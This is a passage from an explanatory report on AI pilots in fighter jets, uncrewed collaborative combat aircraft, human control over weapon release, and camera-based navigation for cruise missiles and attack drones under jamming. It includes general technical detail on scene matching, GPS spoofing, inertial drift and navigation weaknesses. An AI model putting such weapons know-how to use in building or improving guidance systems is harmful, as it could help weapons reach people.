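A second set of tests on the jet that month used another company's AI pilot and stricter safety rules, which prevent an autonomous aircraft from crossing limits its users have set. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the jet will get a radar next.

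There is only one X-62A, so the Air Force and DARPA have modified six ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to get more flying done, under a programme called VENOM. The added equipment lets software control the thrust and the control surfaces without changing the jet's core software. These aircraft started flying in June 2026, and an AI pilot first controlled one in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. On the flight Svan (2026) describes, a test pilot took off and then watched the software fly most of the way. A cockpit switch moves control between the pilot and the software.

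The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* reports that VENOM's AI pilots have fought in simulation since 2024, first one against one and later two against two. DARPA will use the six jets in a follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which aims at long-range combat between groups of aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed that programme until July 2026, said in DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

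### Centaur in the Gripen E

Saab and Helsing started with long-range combat, which Saab compares to chess at supersonic speed. Beyond visual range, opponents see each other only through sensors, and much depends on when they fire and when they turn away. Suppose, for illustration, that two jets 60 kilometres apart fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, and one fires a missile that averages 900. If the target keeps coming, it and the missile close at 1,200 metres per second and meet after 50 seconds. If the target turns and flees as soon as the missile is fired, the closing speed is only 600 metres per second. The missile then needs 100 seconds and must fly 90 kilometres, which may be beyond its range. Firing early may therefore waste the missile, but waiting lets the opponent fire first.

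Centaur's inputs are the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and commanders' tasks. Its outputs cover steering, the use of weapons and communication with other aircraft. In three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, a Gripen E's pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred the jet and cued the pilot to fire simulated missiles. According to Helsing (2025), the flights took place over the Baltic Sea and a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

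Reports conflict on which of these flights faced a real opponent. Felstead dates all three to 28 May and identifies the adversary as a crewed Gripen D, an older model. Helsing gives dates of 28 May and 3 June and mentions a second, human-controlled Gripen without tying it to a particular flight. Saab (2025) mentions a real Gripen D only for the third flight, on 3 June. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) likewise reports that Centaur was ready for a crewed opponent "by the time of the third sortie". The third flight therefore faced a real Gripen D, and the first two probably did not.

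On that third flight, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles. A radar aircraft gave both sides targeting data and command information. In some runs the team cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur would perform without it. An enemy would try to jam those links. Neither company's release gives a score for the engagements.

Saab has stressed that the aircraft was a standard Gripen E. Johan Segertoft, who heads its Gripen business, said it was "not a test aircraft", but Jennings calls it a testbed in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, and it was plainly used as one. Saab's stronger point is that Centaur ran inside the fighter's normal avionics and flew in civil airspace, without a special research jet like the X-62A.

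### Saab's own AI pilots

On 3 November 2026, Saab announced that it had also built and flown its own AI agents in the Gripen E. One controlled the jet in combat scenarios beyond visual range, according to *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026). Others have worked on tasks such as judging the damage after an attack. Saab trains the agents by reinforcement learning. It is also developing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which it can combine with the agents.

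AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab has tested its agents in the air for around two years. That would put the first flights in late 2024, yet in June 2025 Saab presented the Centaur flights as the first with AI in a Gripen E. The earliest agents may have only advised the pilot, or "around two years" may be an overestimate.

The agents are still in trials, but Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that they are ready for operational deployment. He said the only hold-up is how soon Sweden's procurement agency and air force can absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years".

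Saab can now train AI pilots at a new computing centre in Linköping with 1,152 Nvidia processors. AIN reports that the centre can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time Saab's older computers took to run it 1,200 times. Developers can therefore retrain an AI pilot quickly when something changes. The extra runs won't correct a mistake in the simulator, such as a missile that flies farther than the real one.

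### What simulator wins say about combat

Helsing staged a simulator contest in Munich in September 2026 for Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. Centaur flew a simulated CA-1 Europa, the company's planned uncrewed fighter, against a former German military pilot with long experience as a test pilot and a pilot who had flown for the Mexican air force. Both lost several times, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026).

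Together with the 2020 trials and the simulated fights before the X-62A's flights, this makes it hard to doubt that a well-trained program can beat experienced pilots in a simulated duel. But a duel leaves out much of air combat, because it has only one opponent, who is known to be hostile. In a war, a pilot or program would also face jamming, decoys, airliners, several aircraft on each side and an enemy who studies how the program behaves. The CA-1 also hasn't flown yet (Helsing hopes for a first flight in 2027), so nobody can have compared the simulated jet with the real one in flight.

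The Munich result is a rough measure even of duelling skill. The two pilots had left their air forces, and a report of "several" losses doesn't give a win rate. If the software received exact positions while the humans read them off a display, some of its advantage came from the data feed. Simulators can also favour the human, who doesn't have to think while straining against 7 g, although an unfamiliar cockpit may cancel that out.

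The 2025 flights surely happened, since Saab and Helsing both reported them and the Swedish procurement agency paid for them. But the companies' statements are poor evidence of how well the AI performs. "Ready for deployment" and Helsing's "human-level capabilities" are judgments by firms that sell the product and choose the tests. The same caution applies to a prediction by Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and one of the pilots who flew with Centaur, that human pilots who still have a chance against AI will soon become rarer. He may well be right, but testing his prediction would require published results, including losses, from many fights between AI and current pilots in real aircraft. The X-62A's dogfights were a start, but their results are secret.

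### Target choice, information and time to intervene

In these tests, people chose the targets by arranging the opponents in advance, and no public account describes an AI pilot deciding which of several aircraft to attack. In the Gripen E, the person in the cockpit also decided whether to fire, which puts a human in the loop. Saab wrote in its English release that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", while Helsing describes it as giving "fire commands". Centaur's outputs already include the use of weapons, so a designer could connect that output to a real missile and remove the pilot's decision without retraining the program. If the program also chose the target, the result would be an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition.

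A pilot who receives Centaur's cue has the jet's displays and perhaps data from a radar aircraft, but can't see the target itself. The pilot can check that the target on the screen is the intended one, but it is harder to check that this is the right moment to shoot, because a learned program's output does not automatically come with reasons. Segertoft argues that the pilot remains the commander and gains "free brain power" for other things. That could improve the decision to fire, but the pilot could also be busy with those other things when the cue appears and follow it out of habit.

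How long a pilot has to intervene depends on the kind of fight. When two jets approach nose to nose from 2,000 feet apart, a safety pilot has about a second, so preventing a collision has to depend mostly on the automatic limits. Kendall went further about combat, saying, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He thought people could supervise the software but would lose if they tried to intervene. His argument is strongest for dogfights. At long range, a pilot may have several seconds or more to consider a shot, though waiting also gives the opponent time. The cockpit switch would not recall a real missile after launch.

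## Uncrewed jets that fly with fighters: the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has no cockpit, so there is no pilot aboard to take back control, as there was in the X-62A and the Gripen E. It takes orders from the pilot of the crewed fighter it accompanies or from an operator elsewhere. The US Air Force is testing two models, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Each has fired a missile at a simulated target. The Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026, but neither is in service.

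### Flight software, mission software and the operator

Flight software keeps a CCA stable and on course, while mission software decides what course to fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* calls the mission software the "AI pilot", which turns an operator's basic directions into specific manoeuvres. If the operator orders the jet to patrol off a coast, for example, the mission software plans the route and the turns, and the flight software works out how far to move each control surface to make them. The operator assigns the tasks and authorises any use of weapons.

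SpaceWar reports that in one test, one operator on the ground directed a YFQ-42A for four hours while Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace, generated the piloting commands.

General Atomics supplies the YFQ-42A's autopilot, but the Air Force buys mission software separately. The government owns the standard for connecting mission software to the aircraft, so software that meets it should run on either jet. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that the first pairings put Collins's software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A. Later, a YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind and then switched to Anduril's own Lattice without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

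This makes it easier to replace a bad program. But a successful test of Hivemind is weak evidence of how Lattice will behave, even on the same aircraft, so the Air Force has to test each combination of software and aircraft.

### Which parts are learned

The companies have disclosed very little about which functions use machine learning. Shield AI (2026) calls Hivemind an "AI pilot", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes both Hivemind and Sidekick as artificial intelligence, but neither label identifies those functions.

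The suppliers can build pilot software with machine learning. Shield AI provided one of the programs that flew the X-62A. General Atomics flew three reinforcement-learning programs in December 2022, well before the YFQ-42A's first flight. One of them navigated a real aircraft while avoiding threats, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Multiple Missions* (2023). Some of this work has probably reached the CCAs, but the earlier flights don't show what software the CCAs run now.

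| Function | Who provides it | Learned or rule-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the jet stable and on course | The aircraft's maker | Not disclosed, probably mostly rule-based |
| Planning and manoeuvring | Collins, Shield AI or Anduril | Marketed as AI; how much is learned is not disclosed |
| Target recognition | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Authorising a weapon | A human operator | Neither |

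### The April 2026 crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

An aircraft balances around its centre of gravity. If that point is farther back than the autopilot assumes, the nose tends to rise, and the tail has to push harder to hold it down. Take an invented jet with a mass of 4,000 kilograms, which weighs about 39,000 newtons. If the centre of gravity is 10 centimetres behind the assumed point, the unexpected turning effect is:

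39,000 × 0.1 = 3,900 newton-metres

A tail four metres back must supply about 980 newtons to cancel it, roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. An autopilot normally corrects small errors like this by measuring the nose's movement and adjusting. This is harder just after take-off, when the jet is slow and has little height in which to recover. The force from a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the same deflection gives a quarter of the force. An error in the weight makes this worse, because a jet that is heavier than the weight its autopilot uses needs more speed to stay in the air.

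In its statement, General Atomics didn't give the size or direction of the real error. The fault was in the flight software, which is separate from the mission software, and had nothing to do with target recognition or weapons. It looks like an ordinary rule-based fault. Flights resumed in May with corrected software, after a pause of about six weeks.

The Air Force defended its approach as accepting risk in testing to avoid it in operations. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs its fighter programmes, called it "failing forward". That is reasonable while the jet flies alone over a desert, but less so when the same software is flying it a few wingspans from a crewed fighter, because a sudden pitch of the nose could kill someone.

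### The YFQ-44A's missile test

In the first missile tests, the jets carried inert weapons without releasing them so that engineers could check the handling. The next tests covered the data link between aircraft and missile, and simulated orders from an operator had to produce exactly the right response.

On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*:

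1. The jet took off from Edwards Air Force Base.
2. Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, meaning a running estimate of an object's position and movement.
3. An operator ordered the jet to engage that target.
4. The jet fired the missile.

The target was "digital", so it existed only as data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target", but declined to give more details. A missile's radar can't get an echo from such a target, so he presumably meant that the missile steered towards positions it received as data.

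Press accounts differ on whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense calls it a live munition, but Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* reports that an Air Force spokesperson said it was inert. Most likely it had a working motor but no explosive warhead.

The test showed that an operator's order could reach an uncrewed jet and result in a safe launch. That is less than the "end-to-end" strike Shushnar described, because the target arrived as a ready-made track and the jet didn't have to find an aircraft, decide whether it was hostile or hit it.

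### The YFQ-42A's launch and two foreign tests

The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing an AIM-120 at another digital target, and the Air Force announced the launch on 30 November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the release, in which the Air Force said earlier flights had checked that the jet carried out "operator commands" precisely. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) places the launch over the Navy's China Lake range in California and describes the missile as live. Given the confusion in July, "live" may mean only that the motor worked.

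This was the first CCA launch from an internal weapons bay. The YFQ-42A can carry its missiles inside until it fires, which makes it harder to detect. That is an advantage for an aircraft meant to fly ahead of crewed fighters. The YFQ-44A has no bay and carries its missiles under the wings, where they reflect radar. The bay does not affect how the software chooses or identifies a target.

Australia and Turkey had already fired at physical targets. In December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed Boeing jet, to hit what Breaking Defense calls a "fighter-class target drone" with an AIM-120 missile. Turkey's Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet shaped roughly like a fighter, shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. These tests are better evidence that an uncrewed jet can complete an interception, but like the X-62A's intercepts of a T-38, they are poor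 evidence of whether it can identify its target.

### "Will not autonomously employ weapons"

When the U.S. Air Force announced the July launch in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes at the Pentagon, said the tests showed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

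The statements are compatible if the first is about deciding to attack and the second is about carrying out that decision. After the operator orders an attack on one aircraft, the software could fly the jet into range, pass the target's position to the missile, wait for a good moment and release the weapon. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* reads White's words this way, describing a sequence that starts after a human has authorised it. Shushnar's account of the July test also fits this reading. A CCA that works like this is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, because the operator has selected the target.

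White's phrase would also fit an arrangement in which a pilot tells the jet to attack any fighter that crosses a certain line in the next 20 minutes, and the software fires at whatever meets that description. The pilot would have defined the parameters and made a decision without knowing of any particular aircraft the jet might shoot down. Unless the description picked out a specific group of targets, the jet would be selecting its own targets and would count as an autonomous weapon system.

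The first arrangement is the much more likely reading of the July release, given the word "exclusively". But the Air Force doesn't define the parameters in the release, and a software setting could be the only difference between the two arrangements.

For the pilot's decision to have substance, the parameters would have to name a particular track, and the pilot would need to know why somebody thinks it is hostile. They would also have to limit how many missiles the jet may fire, where it may fire them and how long the order stays valid. An order can go stale quickly. If the jet loses track of a target flying at 250 metres per second, the target could afterwards be anywhere in a circle whose area is:

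area = π × (speed × time)²

After 10 seconds, the circle has a radius of 2.5 kilometres and covers about 20 square kilometres. After five minutes, the radius is 75 kilometres and the area nearly 18,000 square kilometres. If there were one other aircraft for every 1,000 square kilometres, the small circle would contain another aircraft about one time in 50, and the large one would contain about 18. If the software may pick up the track again after five minutes, the pilot has in effect authorised an attack on whichever aircraft looks most like the original.

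The parameters therefore need to include conditions that cancel the order, such as a lost track, an airliner entering the area or new data that contradicts the target's identification. The pilot must also have a real part in setting the parameters. They are not really pilot-defined if planners chose every value the day before and the pilot accepts them all with one tap.

### Flying with crewed fighters

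Exercises in 2026 moved towards having a fighter pilot direct a CCA, but only one flew either of the two new jets. In April, airmen from an experimental unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, operated the YFQ-44A from Edwards to practise deploying and maintaining it. In May, an F-35 pilot in a parked jet used a tablet to send manoeuvres and new coordinates to an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes the link as beyond line of sight.

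Over the summer, the YFQ-44A flew alongside F-35s, and the YFQ-42A flew with an F-35A and an F-15E. The fighters were not controlling the drones. Anduril was still working towards a true teaming demonstration, according to *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026). In July, the Air Force took an F-15EX to Kadena Air Base in Japan to test teaming with an MQ-28.

In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled a single YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" and the jet's own software carried them out, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, compares the pilot's role to a quarterback's.

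The F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCAs in service. According to NextGen Defense, the Air Force planned to equip 142 F-22s with control tablets at about $86,000 each, using a jam-resistant data link that the jet already has. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot must supervise the drone while flying and watching for threats. The October demonstration used one drone, but with several, requests to fire could arrive together, leaving the pilot less time to examine each one.

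### The June 2026 production decision

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, four months ahead of schedule. The production versions are called the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, without the Y that marks a prototype. The Air Force wanted more than 150 jets by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000 CCAs of all kinds, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Rogoway reports that by late November the plan was for at least 500 first-generation aircraft by 2032.

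The price is classified, but Helfrich said it meets or beats the goal of one-third the cost of an F-35, or less than about $30 million. He also said the April crash played no part in the decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

The Air Force has ordered the aircraft before choosing the software that will fly them in combat. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI each received six months of funding to improve their mission software. The Air Force will then drop one or two, fund the rest for another six months, and pick a single main supplier by summer 2027. Three other companies stay in a pool from which the Air Force can buy software later.

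The contract ties part of the software fee to operators' feedback and combat performance. This should favour programs that pilots find useful. It could also favour programs that interrupt pilots less often for approval, unless the Air Force also ties the fee to careful human review.

Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reports a separate competition for command and control. That contract, which is also open, may matter just as much for human control because it will presumably shape what operators see and which orders they can give.

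### Who picks the target, and what happens if the link fails

In the July test, a person selected the target by ordering the jet to engage one track. The Air Force has promised that a person will also make that choice in combat, which would keep a human in the loop. But the operator chooses from the tracks on the display, so whatever produces and labels those tracks strongly influences the choice.

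The operator, like a Gripen pilot who receives Centaur's cue to fire, can't see a distant target and may not be told why the software proposes an action. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool, developed with feedback from CCA operators, that is meant to help airmen review missions and understand what the AI did. Its developers acknowledge that the tool is prone to the invented answers and biases of large language models. Even a reliable version wouldn't help a pilot decide during a mission, though it would help with the next one.

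How long an operator has to cancel an attack depends on where the jet is when it gets the order. If it must first fly 30 kilometres to a firing position at 300 metres per second, the operator has 100 seconds. If the target is already in range, the jet may fire only a second or two after the order.

All of this requires a working data link. If the link fails, the flight software can keep the jet in the air, but the designers must decide in advance what happens to the attack. The jet could cancel the attack and fly to a safe area. It could finish an attack the operator had already ordered, which would still be semi-autonomous, but nobody could stop it. Or it could look for new targets that fit the pilot's parameters, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

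The Air Force doesn't appear to have said publicly which of these a CCA will do. Cancelling the attack is safest for anyone the operator has misidentified, but it would let an enemy disarm the jets by jamming them. The Air Force wants CCAs for places where jamming is likely, which creates pressure to let the jets carry on alone. The July 2026 promise was that a human operator keeps command and control "at all times". Taken literally, this rules out attacking new targets without a link, and it is hard to reconcile even with finishing an attack that nobody can call off anymore.

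## Finding the way without satellite signals: cruise missiles and drones

Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator and drown out the satellite signals it uses to find its position. In response, designers have returned to a method older than GPS, in which a weapon works out its position from its own sensors and a stored map. The Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, has navigated this way for decades using hand-written rules. In Ukraine, both sides now do much the same with cheap cameras on drones. Some developers have added learned models, though it is often unclear which drones in combat carry them.

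### Jamming and false signals

A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are very faint when they arrive, and a transmitter on the ground can easily drown them out. The receiver then reports no position, which the drone's software can at least detect.

Spoofing is more dangerous because the spoofer imitates the satellite signals, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the position is false. If a drone is flying east along its planned route and false signals place it 10 kilometres too far south, the autopilot steers north to correct the error. The drone ends up 10 kilometres north of its route while its software shows it on course.

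Russia and Ukraine both use satellite navigation in their long-range drones, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president. In dev.ua's *A military expert explained how Shahed kamikaze drones counteract Ukrainian electronic warfare*, he says that Russia's Shahed attack drones carry antennas that can separate real satellite signals from interference. These antennas make jamming harder but not impossible. Stepanenko (2025) explains in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that both countries hope AI drones will get round jamming, among other benefits.

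### How inertial navigation drifts

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to estimate position, so measurement errors add up too.

Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity. After a minute, the calculated speed is 0.6 metres per second too high. The speed error averaged half that over the minute, so the calculated position is wrong by 0.3 × 60, or 18 metres. In general:

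position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

After ten times as long, ten minutes, the error is a hundred times as large, or 1,800 metres. On flights of an hour or more, the formula overstates the drift from this cause, because a wrong position also makes the computer miscalculate which way is down, and that partly cancels the error. Even so, the weapon may be kilometres off by then, and gyroscope errors add to the drift.

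Better instruments drift more slowly, but they cost too much for a cheap drone. *Guidance and Navigation in the Global Engagement Department* (2010), a tutorial from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the usual remedy of combining several navigation systems and updating them from outside references. The software can use the same predict-and-correct loop as the ship's radar, treating each outside fix as a new reading.

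The cheapest aid is a compass. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Russia's cheap Molniya drone is getting surprisingly simple upgrades* that Russia has added one costing about $2 to the Molniya, a plywood attack drone. A compass keeps the drone pointing the right way but doesn't measure its position. A crosswind of 5 metres per second would push the drone 3 kilometres sideways in ten minutes without changing the compass reading.

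### How the Tomahawk checks its position

The Tomahawk flies a planned route on inertial guidance and corrects for drift along the way. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (Irani and Christ, 1994) describes three sources of correction: terrain height, GPS, and images of the ground.

In terrain contour matching, or TERCOM, the missile measures its height above the ground by radar and subtracts this from its height above sea level to get the height of the ground. It repeats this as it flies, and its computer looks for the most similar row of ground heights on a stored map. Suppose the missile finds ground heights of 40, 55 and 70 metres. One place on the map has heights of 42, 54 and 71, an average difference of 1.3 metres. This is a better match than another place with heights of 60, 50 and 45, where the average difference is nearly 17. On a flat plain, every place would match about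 equally well, so planners have to send the missile over ground that varies in height.

Picture matching is the most precise of the three. Its name is the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator, or DSMAC. Planners start with a reconnaissance photograph, generally weeks or months old. A computer reduces it to a coarse grid and marks each square as light or dark compared with its surroundings. When the missile nears the place, its downward-facing camera takes a series of pictures, lit by a strobe at night, and the onboard computer turns each one into the same kind of grid. It then slides the new grid over the stored one and counts the squares that agree at every possible position:

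match score = squares that agree ÷ squares compared

At a wrong position, about half the squares agree by chance. If 700 of a grid's 1,000 squares agree at the true position, the score there is 70%. If the squares were independent, the highest score among 10,000 wrong positions would be only about 56%. Real squares aren't independent, because a dark square in a wood usually has dark neighbours, so some wrong positions score higher than that.

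Throwing away so much detail saves computing, because the amount needed grows with the fourth power of the resolution. A picture twice as sharp takes 16 times the work. Fine detail also contributes little to a match, and it changes between the photograph and the flight, while the overall pattern lasts longer.

A false match could put a large error into the missile's guidance, so the software doesn't rely on a single picture. The older version of DSMAC compares the positions from three successive pictures with the missile's known motion. It makes a correction only if at least two of them fit. The newer version lines up the scores from successive pictures and adds them. The scores at the true position build up, while the chance scores average out towards 50%. This can reveal the missile's position even when no single picture shows it.

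People do much of the work before launch. An analyst chooses each scene and uses computer models to predict how moving shadows or seasonal changes in foliage will affect the match. The analyst then decides under what conditions the map is reliable enough to use.

GPS reduced the need for all this. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the missile's later Block III version could approach from any direction and needed only one picture scene near the target for full accuracy. The Block III kept the older systems, which now looks wise.

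### What learned vision adds

The light-and-dark grid works best when the photograph is fairly recent and the camera points straight down. A small drone often has a tilted camera, which captures the walls of houses where a satellite image shows roofs. Its operators may also have only a summer satellite picture for a winter flight.

Many matching programs look for features, which are small distinctive patches such as the corner of a roof or a road junction, and describe each one as a list of numbers. In conventional software, engineers wrote the calculation that produces this list, while in learned software a neural network produces it. The network trains on pairs of pictures of the same place in different seasons, in different light or from different angles. Training adjusts it until pictures of the same junction get similar lists and pictures of different junctions get different ones. Snow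 on the roofs then interferes less with matching, if the training pictures included snow.

A camera can also measure movement between position fixes. If a drone is 200 metres up and a point on the ground below shifts by about three degrees from one picture to the next, the drone has moved about 10 metres. Software can follow many such points at once, using either hand-written or learned features. This technique is called visual odometry. Errors still build up, but roughly in proportion to the distance flown rather than to the square of the time. An error of 1% over 50 kilometres comes to 500 metres.

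To remove that error, the drone has to match what it sees to a map. *Unifying UAV Cross-View Geo-Localization via 3D Geometric Perception* (2026) describes a program that builds a 3D model from several drone pictures, then draws it from above to line up with a satellite image. *SatFix* (2026) estimates position and heading directly from one or a few tilted pictures and a satellite image of the area. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) uses the geometry of a city map without any reference photographs. This avoids errors from photographs taken in the wrong season, but a new housing estate missing from the map would still cause problems.

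*Unifying UAV Cross-View Geo-Localization* reports metre-level accuracy on two standard image datasets. That is impressive, but the drone views in one of them, University-1652, originally came from Google Earth's 3D models rather than from a real drone exposed to vibration and bad weather.

Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers score their systems. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts a position as correct if it is within 25 metres of the true one, and *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) includes a success rate at 20 metres. The first paper also classes errors above 50 metres as drift and leaves those stretches of flight out of its average. Suppose eight positions are wrong by 10 metres and two by 500. The average error is 108 metres, but it falls to 10 if the two largest errors are left out. The lower figure is useful to engineers comparing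 matching methods, but people living under the route would care more about the two large errors.

### Drones that navigate by camera in Ukraine

The best-documented case is Susanin, a camera system on Russia's newer long-range attack drones. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, disclosed details of it on 5 October 2026. *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that it was found on two jet-powered drones, a modified Geran-4 and the K5 version of the Geran-5. *Оптична навігація та компас* (Ukrinform, 2026) reports that Russia began using the modified Geran-4 in attacks that autumn. HUR has since described the upgraded Geran-5 as a compact cruise missile, according to *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

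Susanin compares pictures from a downward-facing camera with reference images that the crew loads before launch. HUR calls it a correlation system, and *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes it as close to the Tomahawk's DSMAC, but simplified to save weight and power. It is therefore probably mostly conventional AI, although it is among the newest navigation systems in the war. Such navigation is much easier to adopt than it was in the 1990s, though. Beskrestnov says ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation.

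Susanin is one of several navigation systems used together. Satellite positions, when available, narrow the area the software has to search for a match, and inertial navigation takes over when the camera is no use. The crew also prepares the system for the terrain. It uses straight lines and sharp contrasts over cities, and roads, power lines and riverbeds over plains. In hills, where shadows make landmarks harder to recognize, it is mainly a backup.

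Ukrainian intelligence has been finding another navigation module in Geran drones since late summer 2026, according to *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones* (Militarnyi, 2026). An adviser cited in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) says Russia is also studying how to steer by the Earth's magnetic field.

Smaller Russian drones had image navigation first. Beskrestnov names the Molniya, the Lancet and the V2U, an attack drone that can also search for its own targets. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* reports that the V2U carries satellite receivers as well. As early as March 2025, T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) described Russian forces using AI to guide attack drones optically. However, "AI" in such accounts could mean either a learned model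 or a program that counts matching squares.

*When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) reports that the best medium-range strike drones of Ukraine's special operations forces carry basic camera matching as a backup for when they lose their satellite signal or their link. Ukraine has also tried a system from the US company Vermeer that compares camera images with a 3D map. Fakti.bg describes it as in testing, while razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed* reports that Ukrainian forces have already deployed it at the front. The razomua.media article also mentions that KrattWorks drones navigate with a neural network, one of the few clear public references to learned navigation in this setting. According to razomua.media's *Lucky Strike-2.1*, the maker of another Ukrainian drone says the drone can hold its route by camera after losing GPS completely.

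Good figures on accuracy in combat are missing. Russian sources claim that Susanin brings a drone within a few metres of its target, but they have an interest in saying so. The research papers give measurements, mostly taken in easier conditions than combat.

### Where the camera loses its way

"A drone flying according to terrain imagery is not affected by electronic warfare," Beskrestnov says. This is true of the camera, which receives no radio signal to jam, but that alone doesn't make the drone reliable.

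Fog, heavy rain, haze and darkness sharply reduce Susanin's effectiveness, according to Kryzhanivska. The camera finds almost nothing to match over water, snowfields, steppe and desert, so planners leave position checks out of those stretches or put them at the edges. If the camera finds no match at a checkpoint, the drone uses inertial navigation to continue to the next one.

A drone cruising at 450 kilometres per hour takes 400 seconds to cross 50 kilometres of open water. By the earlier drift formula, with the same accelerometer error and no other correction, it reaches the far shore about 800 metres from its estimated position. The camera can correct the position error only if the stored images cover ground that far off the route.

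Learned features can help the software recognise a village under snow, but an empty snowfield has no features to learn. They also can't help when a landmark has gone. Floods, felled forests and new buildings make reference images out of date, and shelling presumably does so fastest. This dependence on image databases is the main weakness an expert points to in UNN's *Нечувствительные к РЭБ, но зависящие от баз данных* (2026).

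Darkness may hinder camera-guided drones less than expected. Stanovych reports a presidential adviser's warning that Ukraine may have to consider turning off lights, especially along roads and highways, if these drones attack in large numbers at night. That would make sense only if the drones can use lit roads as landmarks.

A false match is usually worse than no match. Two villages along similar roads can look alike from the air, and a neural network trained to match images may give the wrong one a high score. The Tomahawk's old method of checking whether successive matches fit the missile's known motion is just as useful for a drone that uses such a network.

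### A sound decision and the wrong place

In May 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, leading to a top-level resignation there. A Ukrainian official said Russia was spoofing Ukraine's drones and diverting them into the Baltic countries (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*).

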